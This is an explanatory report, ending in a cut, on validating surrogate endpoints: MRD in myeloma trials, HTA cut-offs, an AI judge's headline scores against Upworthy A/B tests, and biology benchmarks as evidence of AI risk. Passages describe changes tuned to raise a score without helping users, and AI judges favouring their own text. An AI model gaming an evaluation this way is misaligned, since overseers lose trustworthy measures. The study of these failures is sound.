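Myeloma trials have become slow because treatment has improved. Newly diagnosed patients now typically live for 7 to 10 years, according to the FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), but the disease usually returns. In a meeting transcript published by the FDA (2024), Ola Landgren of the University of Miami estimates that a trial in newly diagnosed patients needs at least two years for enrolment and can then take more than eight years to show an effect on progression-free survival (PFS).

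The FDA had been granting accelerated approvals based on a quicker measure, the response rate (the share of patients whose disease shrinks by at least half). But more than 90 percent of newly diagnosed patients now respond to treatment, which leaves little room for improvement. If 95 percent of patients respond to the standard drugs, a trial would need nearly 800 patients per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an increase to 98 percent.

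Many patients who respond to treatment still have a few cancer cells that standard tests miss and that later multiply. These remaining cells are called minimal residual disease (MRD). Laboratories look for them in bone marrow, using either the cells' surface markers or a gene sequence specific to the patient's cancer. The usual test can detect one cancer cell among 100,000 normal ones, and patients are MRD-negative if it finds none. The proposed endpoint was the share of patients who were MRD-negative and in complete response (no sign of disease on standard tests) after 9 or 12 months.

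FDA staff illustrated the advantage with MAIA, a trial that added the drug daratumumab to two standard drugs. The response rate was 93 percent with daratumumab and 81 percent without it, a difference of about 12 points. The rate of MRD negativity was 24 percent with daratumumab and about 7 percent without it, a difference of 17 points.

The staff also described BELLINI, a trial in which the new endpoint would have misled them. It tested adding venetoclax to two other myeloma drugs. More patients on venetoclax responded, more became MRD-negative, and PFS improved, but they had a higher risk of death. This is the pattern of the surrogate paradox, in the same disease for which the committee was considering the surrogate.

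### The two meta-analyses

Landgren's group at the University of Miami started with 16 randomized trials. Its main analysis excluded relapsed patients, as well as trials in which too many MRD results were missing or too few patients became MRD-negative. The other group, i2TEAMM, is an international collaboration of academic researchers formed to seek FDA approval for MRD as an endpoint. It identified 29 trials and obtained individual patient data from 20 of them. FDA statisticians then combined data from both groups.

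| | University of Miami | i2TEAMM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 7 | 20 | 18 |
| Patients | 4,907 | 12,316 | 11,019 |
| Patients' disease | Newly diagnosed | Newly diagnosed or relapsed | Newly diagnosed or relapsed |
| Hazard ratio for progression or death, MRD-negative patients against others | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.31 | not given |
| Trial-level R² for PFS | 0.67 to 0.84 | 0.61 to 0.73 | above 0.5 |
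| Trial-level R² for survival | 0.21 to 0.33 | "moderate" | below 0.5 |

The trial-level figures pool all patient types in each analysis. The ranges reflect different calculation methods and, for i2TEAMM, different times of testing. Some trials had too little MRD data to contribute to these figures.

The statisticians measured the individual-level association with an odds ratio, and it was strong in all three analyses. If 75 percent of MRD-negative patients are alive without progression after four years, compared with 33 percent of the others, the odds are 3 to 1 in the first group and about 1 to 2 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 6. The Miami group estimated 4.72 for PFS and 4 for survival. The FDA's estimates ranged from 2.77 to 7.67, depending on the outcome, the type of patient and the time of the test.

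The trial-level results were less consistent. When FDA statisticians analysed each type of patient separately, they found a moderate to strong association with PFS only in newly diagnosed patients who could not have a stem-cell transplant. That result came from seven comparisons. The association was weak or absent in newly diagnosed patients who could have a transplant and in relapsed patients. Pooling the groups raised R² above 0.5, but the statisticians were unsure whether such different trials belonged in one analysis.

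They also calculated surrogate threshold effects. In the most favourable setting, a drug needed an odds ratio of at least 2.12 for MRD negativity to predict a benefit. If 25 percent of the control group became MRD-negative, at least 41 percent of the drug group would have to as well. In the least favourable setting, the threshold was 12.3, which would require 80 percent. Daratumumab's odds ratio in MAIA was about 4.

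MRD was mostly less strongly associated with survival than with PFS. The Miami group pointed to treatment after progression, which can also weaken the link between PFS and survival. The strongest evidence was therefore for MRD as a predictor of PFS, which is itself a surrogate for survival. The FDA accepts PFS as grounds for full approval in myeloma, although it always examines survival too.

### Validated or "reasonably likely"

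The FDA has two main routes to approval. For regular approval, a company must show either clinical benefit (an improvement in how patients feel, function or survive) or an effect on a validated surrogate. Accelerated approval is for drugs that treat serious diseases and offer a meaningful advantage over available treatments. The company can rely on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", or on an intermediate clinical endpoint, an earlier measure of the treatment's effect that meets the same standard. The FDA often requires further trials to confirm the benefit, and it can withdraw the approval if they fail.

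FDA staff told the committee that MRD was not a validated surrogate because it lacked a strong trial-level association. They proposed treating it as an intermediate clinical endpoint, like the response rate. They also said that very few cancer endpoints had met the standard for validation. Most endpoints used for accelerated approval had weak trial-level associations or had never been tested for one, so the evidence for MRD was unusually good by comparison.

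The committee voted unanimously that the evidence supported MRD "as an accelerated approval endpoint", but this did not declare MRD validated. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) record that some members worried that trials using MRD might miss some of a drug's toxicity, and a few thought the evidence was weaker for relapsed patients. Others were confident that the rules of accelerated approval would protect patients.

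Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* that the FDA has not published a numerical threshold for either grade of surrogate. The i2TEAMM group set its own thresholds. It calculated trial-level R² in two ways. One estimate had to exceed 0.8, with a lower confidence limit above 0.6, and neither could fall below 0.7. A validated surrogate also needed a statistically significant individual-level odds ratio above 3. The group originally hoped to validate MRD but settled for showing that it was reasonably likely to predict benefit.

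Under i2TEAMM's rules, a surrogate can reach this lower grade without any trial-level association if its individual-level odds ratio is significant and above 3. This requirement is weak enough that a surrogate like the one in the previous section's four invented trials could pass, even though it gave no information about which drugs prolonged life. Nicole Gormley of the FDA reminded the committee that extra heartbeats had also predicted deaths before the CAST trial.

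Ge and colleagues, from the University of North Carolina and AstraZeneca, tested the statistical method on simulated trials where they knew the right answer, and found that it greatly exaggerated individual-level associations. When the true odds ratio was 1, meaning no association, the average estimate was about 5.6, above i2TEAMM's threshold of 3. MRD's prognostic value doesn't depend on this method, because simpler comparisons of MRD-negative and other patients also showed large differences. But for a less well-studied surrogate, a high odds ratio from this method would be poor evidence on its own.

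When the true association was strong, the trial-level estimates were instead too low. With a true R² of 0.95, the average estimate was 0.70, and with a true R² of 0.65 it was 0.56. The moderate results for MRD could therefore come from a mediocre surrogate or from a much better one than they suggest, and we cannot tell which from the available trials.

MRD qualified mainly on its individual-level association, a kind of evidence that AI benchmarks can seldom provide.

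### The draft guidance of January 2026

The FDA issued draft guidance on MRD in January 2026. It had originally planned to do so in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA outlines draft policy on MRD, complete response for accelerated approvals*. The draft covers both MRD and complete response as endpoints for accelerated approval. It allows trials without a control group but prefers randomized trials, in which a company can use the same patients for both approvals:

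1. Enrol all the patients and randomize them to the new drug or standard treatment.
2. Compare MRD negativity at a time chosen in advance, such as 9 or 12 months, and seek accelerated approval if the drug does better.
3. Continue to follow the patients, and use PFS or survival to seek regular approval.

The company should complete enrolment before step 2, partly because patients in the control group might leave if early results leaked. During step 2 it may also need to check survival for signs of harm, although few patients will have died by then. This design requires the company to keep measuring the outcome that MRD stands in for. Every completed trial would also supply another pair of effects for judging MRD as a surrogate.

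The draft also says there is not enough evidence to use MRD in trials of maintenance treatment, in early conditions that may turn into active myeloma, or in disease outside the bone marrow. The meta-analyses included no trials of CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors engineer a patient's immune cells to attack the cancer, and the FDA says it does not know whether the results apply to these treatments. Landgren told Fierce Biotech that patients who receive them can become MRD-negative quickly but take much longer to reach complete response, so an endpoint that combines the two may not suit these treatments.

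The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* (Craven, 2026) reported on the public comments. Commenters wanted more examples of appropriate use and asked the FDA to consider extending the guidance to other blood cancers.

*BMS bags first FDA approval for CELMoD franchise* (Liu, 2026) reports that the FDA approved the myeloma drug iberdomide in August 2026. The International Myeloma Foundation's *FAQs on the FDA Accelerated Approval of Zenbexus (Iberdomide)* describe this as an accelerated approval for relapsed or resistant disease, in combination with two other drugs. Companies can still seek accelerated approval based on response rates, so an accelerated approval does not necessarily mean that the FDA relied on MRD.

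### The surrogate table

The FDA published a table of acceptable surrogates in 2018. It lists more than 100 (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025, *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*). A company can look up a disease and see which surrogates might support regular or accelerated approval. For chronic kidney disease, for example, the table lists measures of kidney function as grounds for regular approval.

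Critics complain that the table omits the evidence behind each entry. That evidence varies greatly. Taylor and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 66 kidney trials, in which a treatment's effect on how fast kidney function declined predicted its effect on serious kidney outcomes with a trial-level R² of 0.97. For other entries, perhaps nobody has compared the surrogate with the true endpoint across trials.

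Such gaps were common in cancer, according to an earlier review cited in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017). From 2009 to 2014, 25 accelerated approvals and 30 regular ones relied on surrogates. Researchers had published no trial-level validation of the surrogates used in 21 of the accelerated approvals and 15 of the regular ones. Only three of the regular approvals used a surrogate whose trial-level correlation with survival reached 0.85. A table that omits such differences can show companies what the FDA will accept, but not how far doctors should trust the result.

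### Stricter standards for paying for drugs

After a regulator approves a drug, many health systems ask a separate health technology assessment (HTA) agency whether the drug is worth paying for. HTA agencies have been more sceptical of surrogates than regulators have. They compare a drug's benefit with that of existing treatments, and often with its price, so they need to know how much patients will benefit, not just that a surrogate predicts some benefit.

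Many HTA researchers use the Ciani framework, which grades evidence in three levels:

- Level 3 is biological plausibility: the surrogate lies on the disease's path to the outcome.
- Level 2 is an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients.
- Level 1 is an association between treatment effects on the two, from randomized trials.

HTA agencies give most weight to level 1 evidence. The trials behind it should match the new drug's disease, stage of treatment, drug class and comparison treatment, or the evidence may no longer count as level 1. Taylor and colleagues give the example of cholesterol, which is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths with statins but seems to predict them less well with fibrates, another class of drugs. MRD has good evidence at levels 3 and 2, and patchy evidence at level 1.

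Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) goes further and sets numerical cut-offs. Kemp and Prasad summarize them as follows:

| Verdict | Trial-level correlation, R | Equivalent R² |
|---|---|---|
| Proven validity | Lower 95% confidence limit at least 0.85 | at least 0.72 |
| Unclear validity | Between the other two categories | — |
| Proven lack of validity | Upper 95% confidence limit at most 0.7 | at most 0.49 |

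These cut-offs are values of the correlation R, but they are easy to misread as values of R². Kemp and Prasad introduce them as a guide to interpreting R², but their table applies them to R. Taylor and colleagues describe the upper cut-off as a correlation of 0.85, equivalent to an R² of about 0.72. Anyone who mistook the lower cut-off of 0.7 for an R² would reject surrogates with correlations as high as about 0.84.

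Applying the cut-offs to confidence limits makes the standard strict when there are few trials. If researchers knew each trial's effects exactly, they would need a correlation of about 0.96 across ten trials for the lower limit to reach 0.85. They would need about 0.98 across seven, the number of comparisons in the FDA's most favourable myeloma analysis. PFS in advanced colorectal cancer would count as proven with all ten trials, since its lower limit was 0.94. Without the influential 150-patient trial, the lower limit was 0.44, and the validity of PFS would be unclear.

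Kemp and Prasad call the cut-offs arbitrary but useful as a rule of thumb. No theory explains why 0.85 should be enough and 0.84 too little, and the acceptable amount of error surely depends on the severity of the disease, the drug's side effects and the alternatives. But a fixed cut-off prevents a company from choosing one after seeing the results. Germany also allows some flexibility, because an effect larger than the surrogate threshold effect can count in a drug's favour even if the surrogate has not met the cut-offs.

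Taylor and colleagues reviewed health technology assessment in six European countries and found that only the German and British agencies spelled out their scientific requirements for validating surrogates. An earlier study of nine agencies found that 61 of 291 assessments relied on surrogates, and that the agencies treated the evidence inconsistently.

### Earlier access or unproven drugs

Supporters of accelerated approval stress that waiting harms patients. Landgren told the committee that up to 35 percent of myeloma patients never reach their next course of treatment, so a drug that is approved late, or only for use after other drugs have failed, will not reach many who could have benefited. A trial that takes two years to enrol patients and one more to measure MRD could support approval after about three years instead of more than ten, giving patients access roughly seven years sooner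 if the drug works.

If the drug does not work, patients may take it for those seven years before the trial shows this. Kemp and Prasad report what happened to 36 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on surrogates more than a decade ago, through either regular or accelerated approval. The median follow-up was 4.4 years.

| Later evidence on survival | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Improved survival in a randomized trial | 5 |
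| Did not improve survival | 18 |
| Effect still unknown | 13 |

A drug can improve quality of life without prolonging survival, but researchers found a clear improvement for only one of the 18. The other 17 had no clear benefit for survival or quality of life, and the FDA had withdrawn approval for only one of them. Some of the negative trials may have missed a real survival benefit because patients in the control group later received the drug. The 13 drugs whose effect on survival is unknown are harder to defend, because without a completed trial neither supporters nor critics can show that they were right.

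Surrogates may also save less time than the comparison with survival suggests, because companies can use them to test drugs in patients at an earlier stage, whose cancer takes longer to progress. Kemp and Prasad compare trials of two breast cancer drugs, T-DM1 and pertuzumab. The T-DM1 trial enrolled relapsed patients and measured survival, while the pertuzumab trial enrolled patients receiving their first treatment for advanced disease and measured PFS. Both trials took about three and a half years from enrolment to results, but the pertuzumab trial opened up a larger market. In myeloma, researchers want to test drugs in newly diagnosed patients because treatment works best then. But these patients have years to live, and testing drugs on them exposes them to any toxicity that MRD does not capture.

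In December 2022, after the approvals in that record, Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail. Kemp and Prasad had asked for a stricter rule, under which companies could rely on an unvalidated surrogate only after fully enrolling a trial that measures survival or quality of life. The randomized design in the myeloma guidance comes close to this, although the draft lets companies treat survival as a secondary or safety endpoint. A trial without a control group can also still support accelerated approval, and a separate trial is then needed to find out whether the drug helps patients.

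## Upworthy headlines: AI-judged scores compared with live experiments

Companies that run websites and apps can check a surrogate much faster than drug companies can. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product, often getting a result within weeks. Upworthy, a website that specialized in viral stories, ran more than 32,000 such tests of its headlines between 2013 and 2015, and the results are public.

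In an October 2026 preprint, Schultzberg of Spotify used some of these tests to try out a method for deciding when a team can rely on a score instead of an A/B test. Each product change again replaces a trial. S is the change in an offline score (one that involves no users), and T is the change in users' behaviour.

### Four kinds of validity

Someone who calls an AI evaluation valid could be making any of four claims. The table illustrates them with the earlier example of a customer-support assistant and its AI judge.

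| Level | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The judge marks a reply as good when a human grader would | Agreement between the judge and human graders |
| Cross-system | Models with higher scores are the ones people prefer | Benchmark rankings compared with human preferences |
| Unit | Among users with the same S, T does not depend on which version they got | S and T measured for the same users |
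| Trial | A change's effect on the score predicts its effect on users | Many past changes, each with a score difference and an A/B test |

A team that wants to release a change based on its score needs trial-level evidence. The unit-level claim is Prentice's independence condition.

Schultzberg proves that neither the unit-level claim nor the trial-level claim implies the other. Suppose four product changes affect T only through S, so Prentice's conditions hold for each.

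| Change | Effect on S | Effect on T per unit of S | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The effect on S gives no information about whether a change helps or harms users, because the link between S and T differs from one change to the next. In the earlier example of four invented cancer trials, the drugs also affected survival by routes other than S, but this example shows that the trial-level association can be zero even without such routes.

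Suppose instead that S and T are separate, noisy measurements of the same improvement. Every change has the same average effect on both, so its effect on S predicts its effect on T perfectly. But each user's S is partly noise, so among users with the same S, those who got the better version will still tend to have a better T, and Prentice's condition fails. A benchmark could therefore be a good trial-level surrogate even though nobody can measure S and T for the same person.

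### Correcting for noise in both effects

A team can only estimate the effects of its past changes. The estimated effect on the score depends on which test questions the team used, and the estimated effect on users depends on who took part in the A/B test.

Schultzberg illustrates the problem with invented figures for the support assistant. Across past changes, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4, and the true effects on the share of problems resolved have a variance of 0.09, both measured in percentage points. The true R² between them is 0.6. Estimation error adds 1 to the first variance and 0.09 to the second, so real differences account for 4/5 = 0.8 of the variation in the estimated score effects and 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 of the variation in the estimated outcome effects. The team would therefore observe an R² of

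0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24,

and might abandon a useful score.

The team can correct R² by subtracting the error variances, which it can calculate from the size of each test. In this example, the covariance between the effects is about 0.465, so the uncorrected R² is 0.465²/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24 and the corrected R² is 0.465²/(4 × 0.09) = 0.60. The covariance needs no correction if the two errors are independent, which is plausible if the test questions and the users are separate.

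If an AI judge instead scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures, the errors will probably be correlated. When the true R² is 0.6, the method estimates it as 0.86 with an error correlation of 0.3, and as 0.98 with a correlation of 0.5. Cancer researchers have the same problem when they estimate effects on PFS and survival from the same patients. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy for companies with many users. The company randomly splits the users in each experiment into two groups, then estimates the effect on S in one and on T in the other.

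The correction makes estimates more accurate on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 past changes, with a true R² of 0.5 and as much estimation error as real variation. The uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones 0.53, but individual corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17.

### When to release, reject or test a change

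To decide about a particular change, the team needs to predict its effect on T. In the example, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the share of problems resolved by 0.05 points. For a new change with an observed score gain of x, the predicted effect on T is

0.05 + 0.093·(x − 0.5).

The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the observed score gains, or 0.465/5 = 0.093. The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216.

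Suppose the team accepts at most a 10 percent risk that a change it releases does not help users. If the effects are normally distributed, the predicted effect must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. Setting the formula equal to 0.277 gives x = 2.94. Setting it equal to −0.277 gives x = −3.02, below which a change has less than a 10 percent chance of helping. The team therefore releases changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points, rejects those that lower it by 3.02 points or more, and runs an A/B test on the rest. (The upper limit is a version of the surrogate threshold effect used in cancer trials.)

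The risk is 10 percent only at the threshold. Larger gains are safer, so on average about 5 percent of the released changes would fail to help. But the team would still have to test most changes, as these figures for the same 10 percent risk show:

| True R² | Release above | Released | Rejected | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
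| 0.9 | +1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Myeloma researchers found an R² of roughly 0.6 between effects on minimal residual disease and effects on progression-free survival. With the same R² here, the team could skip only a fifth of its A/B tests, and even with an R² of 0.9 it could skip fewer than half. A more precise score helps somewhat. With an R² of 0.6, halving the score's standard error from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the release threshold to 2.36 points, and doubling it to 2 raises the threshold to 5.18.

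In practice the team has to estimate these quantities from its own records. Schultzberg simulated this with a target risk of 5 percent. With 100 past changes, one log in five produced a rule whose released changes failed more than 5 percent of the time, and in the worst case they failed 17 percent of the time. With 400 past changes, 6 percent of logs produced such a rule. Developers can add to the risk if they revise each change until its score just passes the threshold, because most released changes will then have close to the maximum risk instead of the lower average.

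### Bias in the AI judge

Adding test questions reduces random error in the score but does not correct for a judge that treats the two versions differently. Suppose 63 percent of the old version's replies and 65 percent of the new version's are good, and the judge correctly recognizes 90 percent of good replies and 95 percent of bad ones.

| | Old version | New version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
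| Replies that are good | 63% | 65% | +2.0 |
| Replies marked good, if the judge is equally accurate on both versions | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.7 |
| Replies marked good, if the judge recognizes only 87% of the new version's good replies | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |

A judge that is equally accurate on both versions shrinks the gain by 15 percent. If it shrinks every change by the same proportion, R² stays the same. But if the judge is three percentage points less sensitive to good replies from the new version, a real improvement shows up as a slight loss.

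This could happen when the two versions write in different styles. Researchers have found, for example, that AI judges favour text they generated themselves. Switching to a different underlying model seems more likely to cause such a bias than slightly revising the assistant's instructions.

The team can check whether the judge is equally accurate on both versions by having people grade a sample of replies from each. The check needs to be precise, because if the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, an observed loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2.

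### The headline results

Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for an article, and the site showed each visitor one at random and recorded whether they clicked. *LOLA* (2024) reports that the site showed each version an average of 3,569 times and that 1.52 percent of these views led to a click. With that many views per headline, the difference between two click rates has a standard error of about 0.29 percentage points, so one headline would need over a third more clicks than another for the difference to be statistically significant.

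Schultzberg started with 4,873 tests that the archive's maintainers had released for exploratory analysis. He removed 1,050 with faulty randomization. *TEA-Time* (2026) explains that between June 2013 and January 2014, a misconfigured cache showed every visitor the same version at any given time instead of choosing one at random for each visitor. He also dropped headlines that too few people had seen and kept only one comparison per test so that the errors would be independent, which left 183 headline changes.

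The score came from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, which rated each headline five times from 0 to 100 on how clearly the headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to make them click. The true endpoint was the click rate.

Noise should have lowered R² by only about a third, because real differences accounted for an estimated 93 percent of the variation in the score effects and 74 percent of the variation in the click effects. Even after correcting for noise, R² was just 0.023. A rough calculation from the number of headlines suggests that the true value is unlikely to be much above 0.10.

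At a 10 percent risk, a team would need a score gain of 134 points to release a headline without testing it. The scale ends at 100, so every change would need an A/B test under this rule. This is sensible because a weak surrogate should lead to more testing, and Upworthy could test headlines easily. An evaluator whose true endpoint is a serious harm may not be able to run such a test.

The main limitation is that the judge rated how informative a headline was, while the outcome was clicks. A headline that gives away the whole story may be clear but give readers no reason to click. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI judge could predict clicks if asked to. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses AI judges to predict which of two Upworthy headlines had the higher click rate. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which Schultzberg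 co-wrote, focuses on 417 tests in which only one of the two headlines contained a question, to see whether AI predictions can recover the question's effect on clicks.

The mismatch still illustrates why output-level validation is not enough. Even if GPT-4o-mini had agreed perfectly with human ratings of clarity, its scores would have been almost useless for choosing headlines that attract clicks.

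The other limitation is that the 183 changes were of ten different kinds, which Schultzberg defined by the text features a headline gained or lost. Each kind had between 9 and 27 examples. The highest R² for any kind was 0.15, and the data for every kind were compatible with no relationship. The score might work for one kind of change, but finding out would take many more tests.

### Mixing different kinds of change

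Combining all the changes gives a larger sample but can create an association that does not exist within any one kind of change. Suppose that model replacements raise both S and T by an average of 3 units, and that prompt revisions lower both by an average of 3. Within each kind, the effects on S and T are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. R² is then 0 for model replacements, 0 for prompt revisions, and 0.81 for the two combined. The combined figure reflects only that model replacements work better than prompt revisions, which does not help a team choose between two prompts.

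Schultzberg considers benchmark comparisons across very different AI models an extreme case of this problem. He also simulated two kinds of change, with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02 separately and 0.27 together. When a team applied a rule based on both kinds to the second kind, 10.6 percent of the released changes failed to help, more than twice the 5 percent target. A rule based on the second kind alone would have required a score gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to a test.

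Schultzberg therefore advises teams to define the kinds of change before they estimate anything, but teams may not know about every relevant difference. In another simulation, one change in five came from an unrecognized group with a weaker link between S and T. The method estimated the overall R² almost correctly, but 26 percent of released changes failed to help, against a target of at most 10 percent.

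A team's records can also mislead if it ran A/B tests only on changes that had already done well offline. That selection narrows the range of score effects, which usually makes an association look weaker. But the range can become so narrow that the correction subtracts more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this produces an estimated R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6.

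### How random audits detect drift

Once the team follows the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes with score effects between −3.02 and +2.94 points. It releases changes with larger gains without testing them, so it no longer learns how they affect users. Schultzberg proves that the team cannot work out the failure rate among these released changes from the remaining A/B tests, because any rate from 0 to 100 percent is compatible with the same test results.

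This matters because developers may find ways to raise the score that do not help users. Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes per period. Up to the seventh period, larger score gains accompany larger benefits. From then on, any gain beyond 2 points makes the outcome worse. The team still releases about 19 changes per period, but 31 percent of them fail to help, three times the maximum it intended. A statistical check on the changes that were still A/B tested detects the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs.

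The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes the team would otherwise release untested. The sample must be random so that it represents the rest. In the example, the sampled changes should raise the share of problems resolved by an average of 0.38 points, and the team can investigate if the actual average is lower.

When the simulated team audited 40 percent of these changes, it detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. The number of released changes that failed to help after the seventh period fell from 59 to 23 per run. A smaller audit would also detect the problem, but more slowly. Schultzberg does not settle what fraction is best.

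Audits need not delay a release, because they can run alongside it while a small share of users keep the old version. But auditing 40 percent of 19 releases adds seven or eight experiments per period, which reduces the savings from using the score. The FDA's preferred design for myeloma trials serves a similar purpose, because the company keeps following patients after MRD has supported an early approval.

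Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, use the same principle within a single study. They collect AI predictions for everyone and real outcomes for only some people, then use the real outcomes to correct errors in the predictions. With a large enough sample, their estimates are at least as precise as estimates from the real outcomes alone, even when the predictions are poor.

### The surrogate index

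Companies used short experiments to predict long-term effects long before they used AI judges. The surrogate index, which Stijven and Gilbert use for vaccine trials, comes from economics. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025, first a working paper in 2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several early outcomes into a single prediction of a later one.

Suppose a school experiment with smaller classes raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, but the pupils will not finish school for years. In separate records of older pupils, each extra maths point is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra reading point with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

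This works under three assumptions. Researchers must assign the treatment at random or adjust for every relevant difference between the groups. Prentice's independence condition must hold for the early outcomes taken together. And the early outcomes must predict the later one in the same way in both data sets, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers cannot test Prentice's condition when no data set includes both the treatment and the later outcome.

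Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s with nine years of follow-up. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. They set aside the Riverside participants' later outcomes and used data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted long-term employment. With only the first six quarters of Riverside data, the method gave an estimate close to the nine-year result, with a standard error 35 percent smaller.

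The true endpoint was average employment over all 36 quarters, including the six used as surrogates, so part of the agreement was automatic. The smaller standard error does not account for the chance that the assumptions are wrong. A successful prediction in one place is a single comparison of effects, which cannot show that the relationship will hold elsewhere, as in drug trials. Athey and colleagues propose building a "library" of indices checked in many studies, which would provide the missing trial-level evidence.

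The index also usually includes traits recorded before treatment, as Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*. Drug regulators generally do not accept these traits as part of an endpoint, partly because a company could use them to manipulate the estimated effect. Margueritte and colleagues instead look for simpler formulas that use only measurements taken after treatment begins.

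### Netflix's check on 200 experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked the index against 200 past A/B tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, which included 1,098 new versions. For each version, they predicted the average effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measurement, then compared the prediction with the actual result.

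The two methods reached the same conclusion about statistical significance in about 95 percent of cases. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant, so a method that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed 79 percent of the time. If Netflix launched every version with a significant benefit, the comparison would be as follows:

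- Of the versions that Netflix would launch after 63 days, the 14-day index identified 65 percent.
- Of the versions that Netflix would launch using the index, 79 percent also had a significant benefit after 63 days.
- None of the versions that the index favoured had a significant harmful effect after 63 days.

As with GAIN, the early measurements were part of the outcome, since 14 of the 63 days counted towards both. Both results also came from the same users, so chance differences between the groups would have made the results agree more often.

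Zhang and colleagues argue that the index is worth using even though it misses a third of the improvements. Netflix would need about 50% more experiments to find the same number of improvements, but with two-week tests it could run up to four times as many. A company looking for improvements can make up for a missed one by finding another, but the argument does not apply to safety, because finding more harmless changes would not make up for releasing a harmful one.

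Later work at Netflix used evidence from only one class of change. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), researchers assessed a new short-term metric on 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the future tests that would use it. Netflix adopted the metric and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper.

### Where short experiments mislead

Sigerson and colleagues base their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that a change seldom has opposite effects in the short and long run, but that changes to content quality are an exception. In one experiment, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Clicks on a headline may therefore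 be a poor surrogate for whether readers keep coming back, so even a score that predicted Upworthy's clicks perfectly could have led the site to choose headlines that made readers less likely to return.

The participants also thought that surrogates generally work only for experiments of the same class. One described how a company could make a surrogate unreliable by trying to raise it. Suppose past experiments show that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company starts sending everyone a notification on the seventh day, more of them will be active that day, but they may be no more likely to stay.

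Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires some long experiments, and that many companies have too few. The available experiments are also a biased sample, because companies usually stop a test early if the change looks clearly harmful. As a result, they have much more evidence about how well surrogates predict benefits than about how well they predict harm.

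## Virology tests: AI benchmark scores compared with laboratory performance

Nobody can run an experiment whose outcome is an epidemic, so developers have relied heavily on written tests of biological knowledge to judge whether an AI system could help someone create a dangerous virus. By early 2025, the best systems scored higher than experts on these tests. That summer, researchers ran a randomized trial to see whether such systems helped beginners do laboratory work.

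### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the non-profit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about why virology experiments go wrong and how to fix them, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Respondents see a list of statements and must pick all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand.

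Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 percent of them. More recent models score between 55 and 61 percent.

Developers used to treat a score below expert level as evidence that a model posed little risk. That argument stopped working once models beat the experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help untrained people develop biological weapons. Hindustan Times reports that test scores influenced such decisions. Governments make similar inferences, and Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests whether models can plan biological experiments.

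A high score is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not measure uplift, the improvement in what people achieve with access to the system. The score would predict uplift only if beginners could ask the right questions, recognize wrong answers and carry out the advice by hand.

### The laboratory trial

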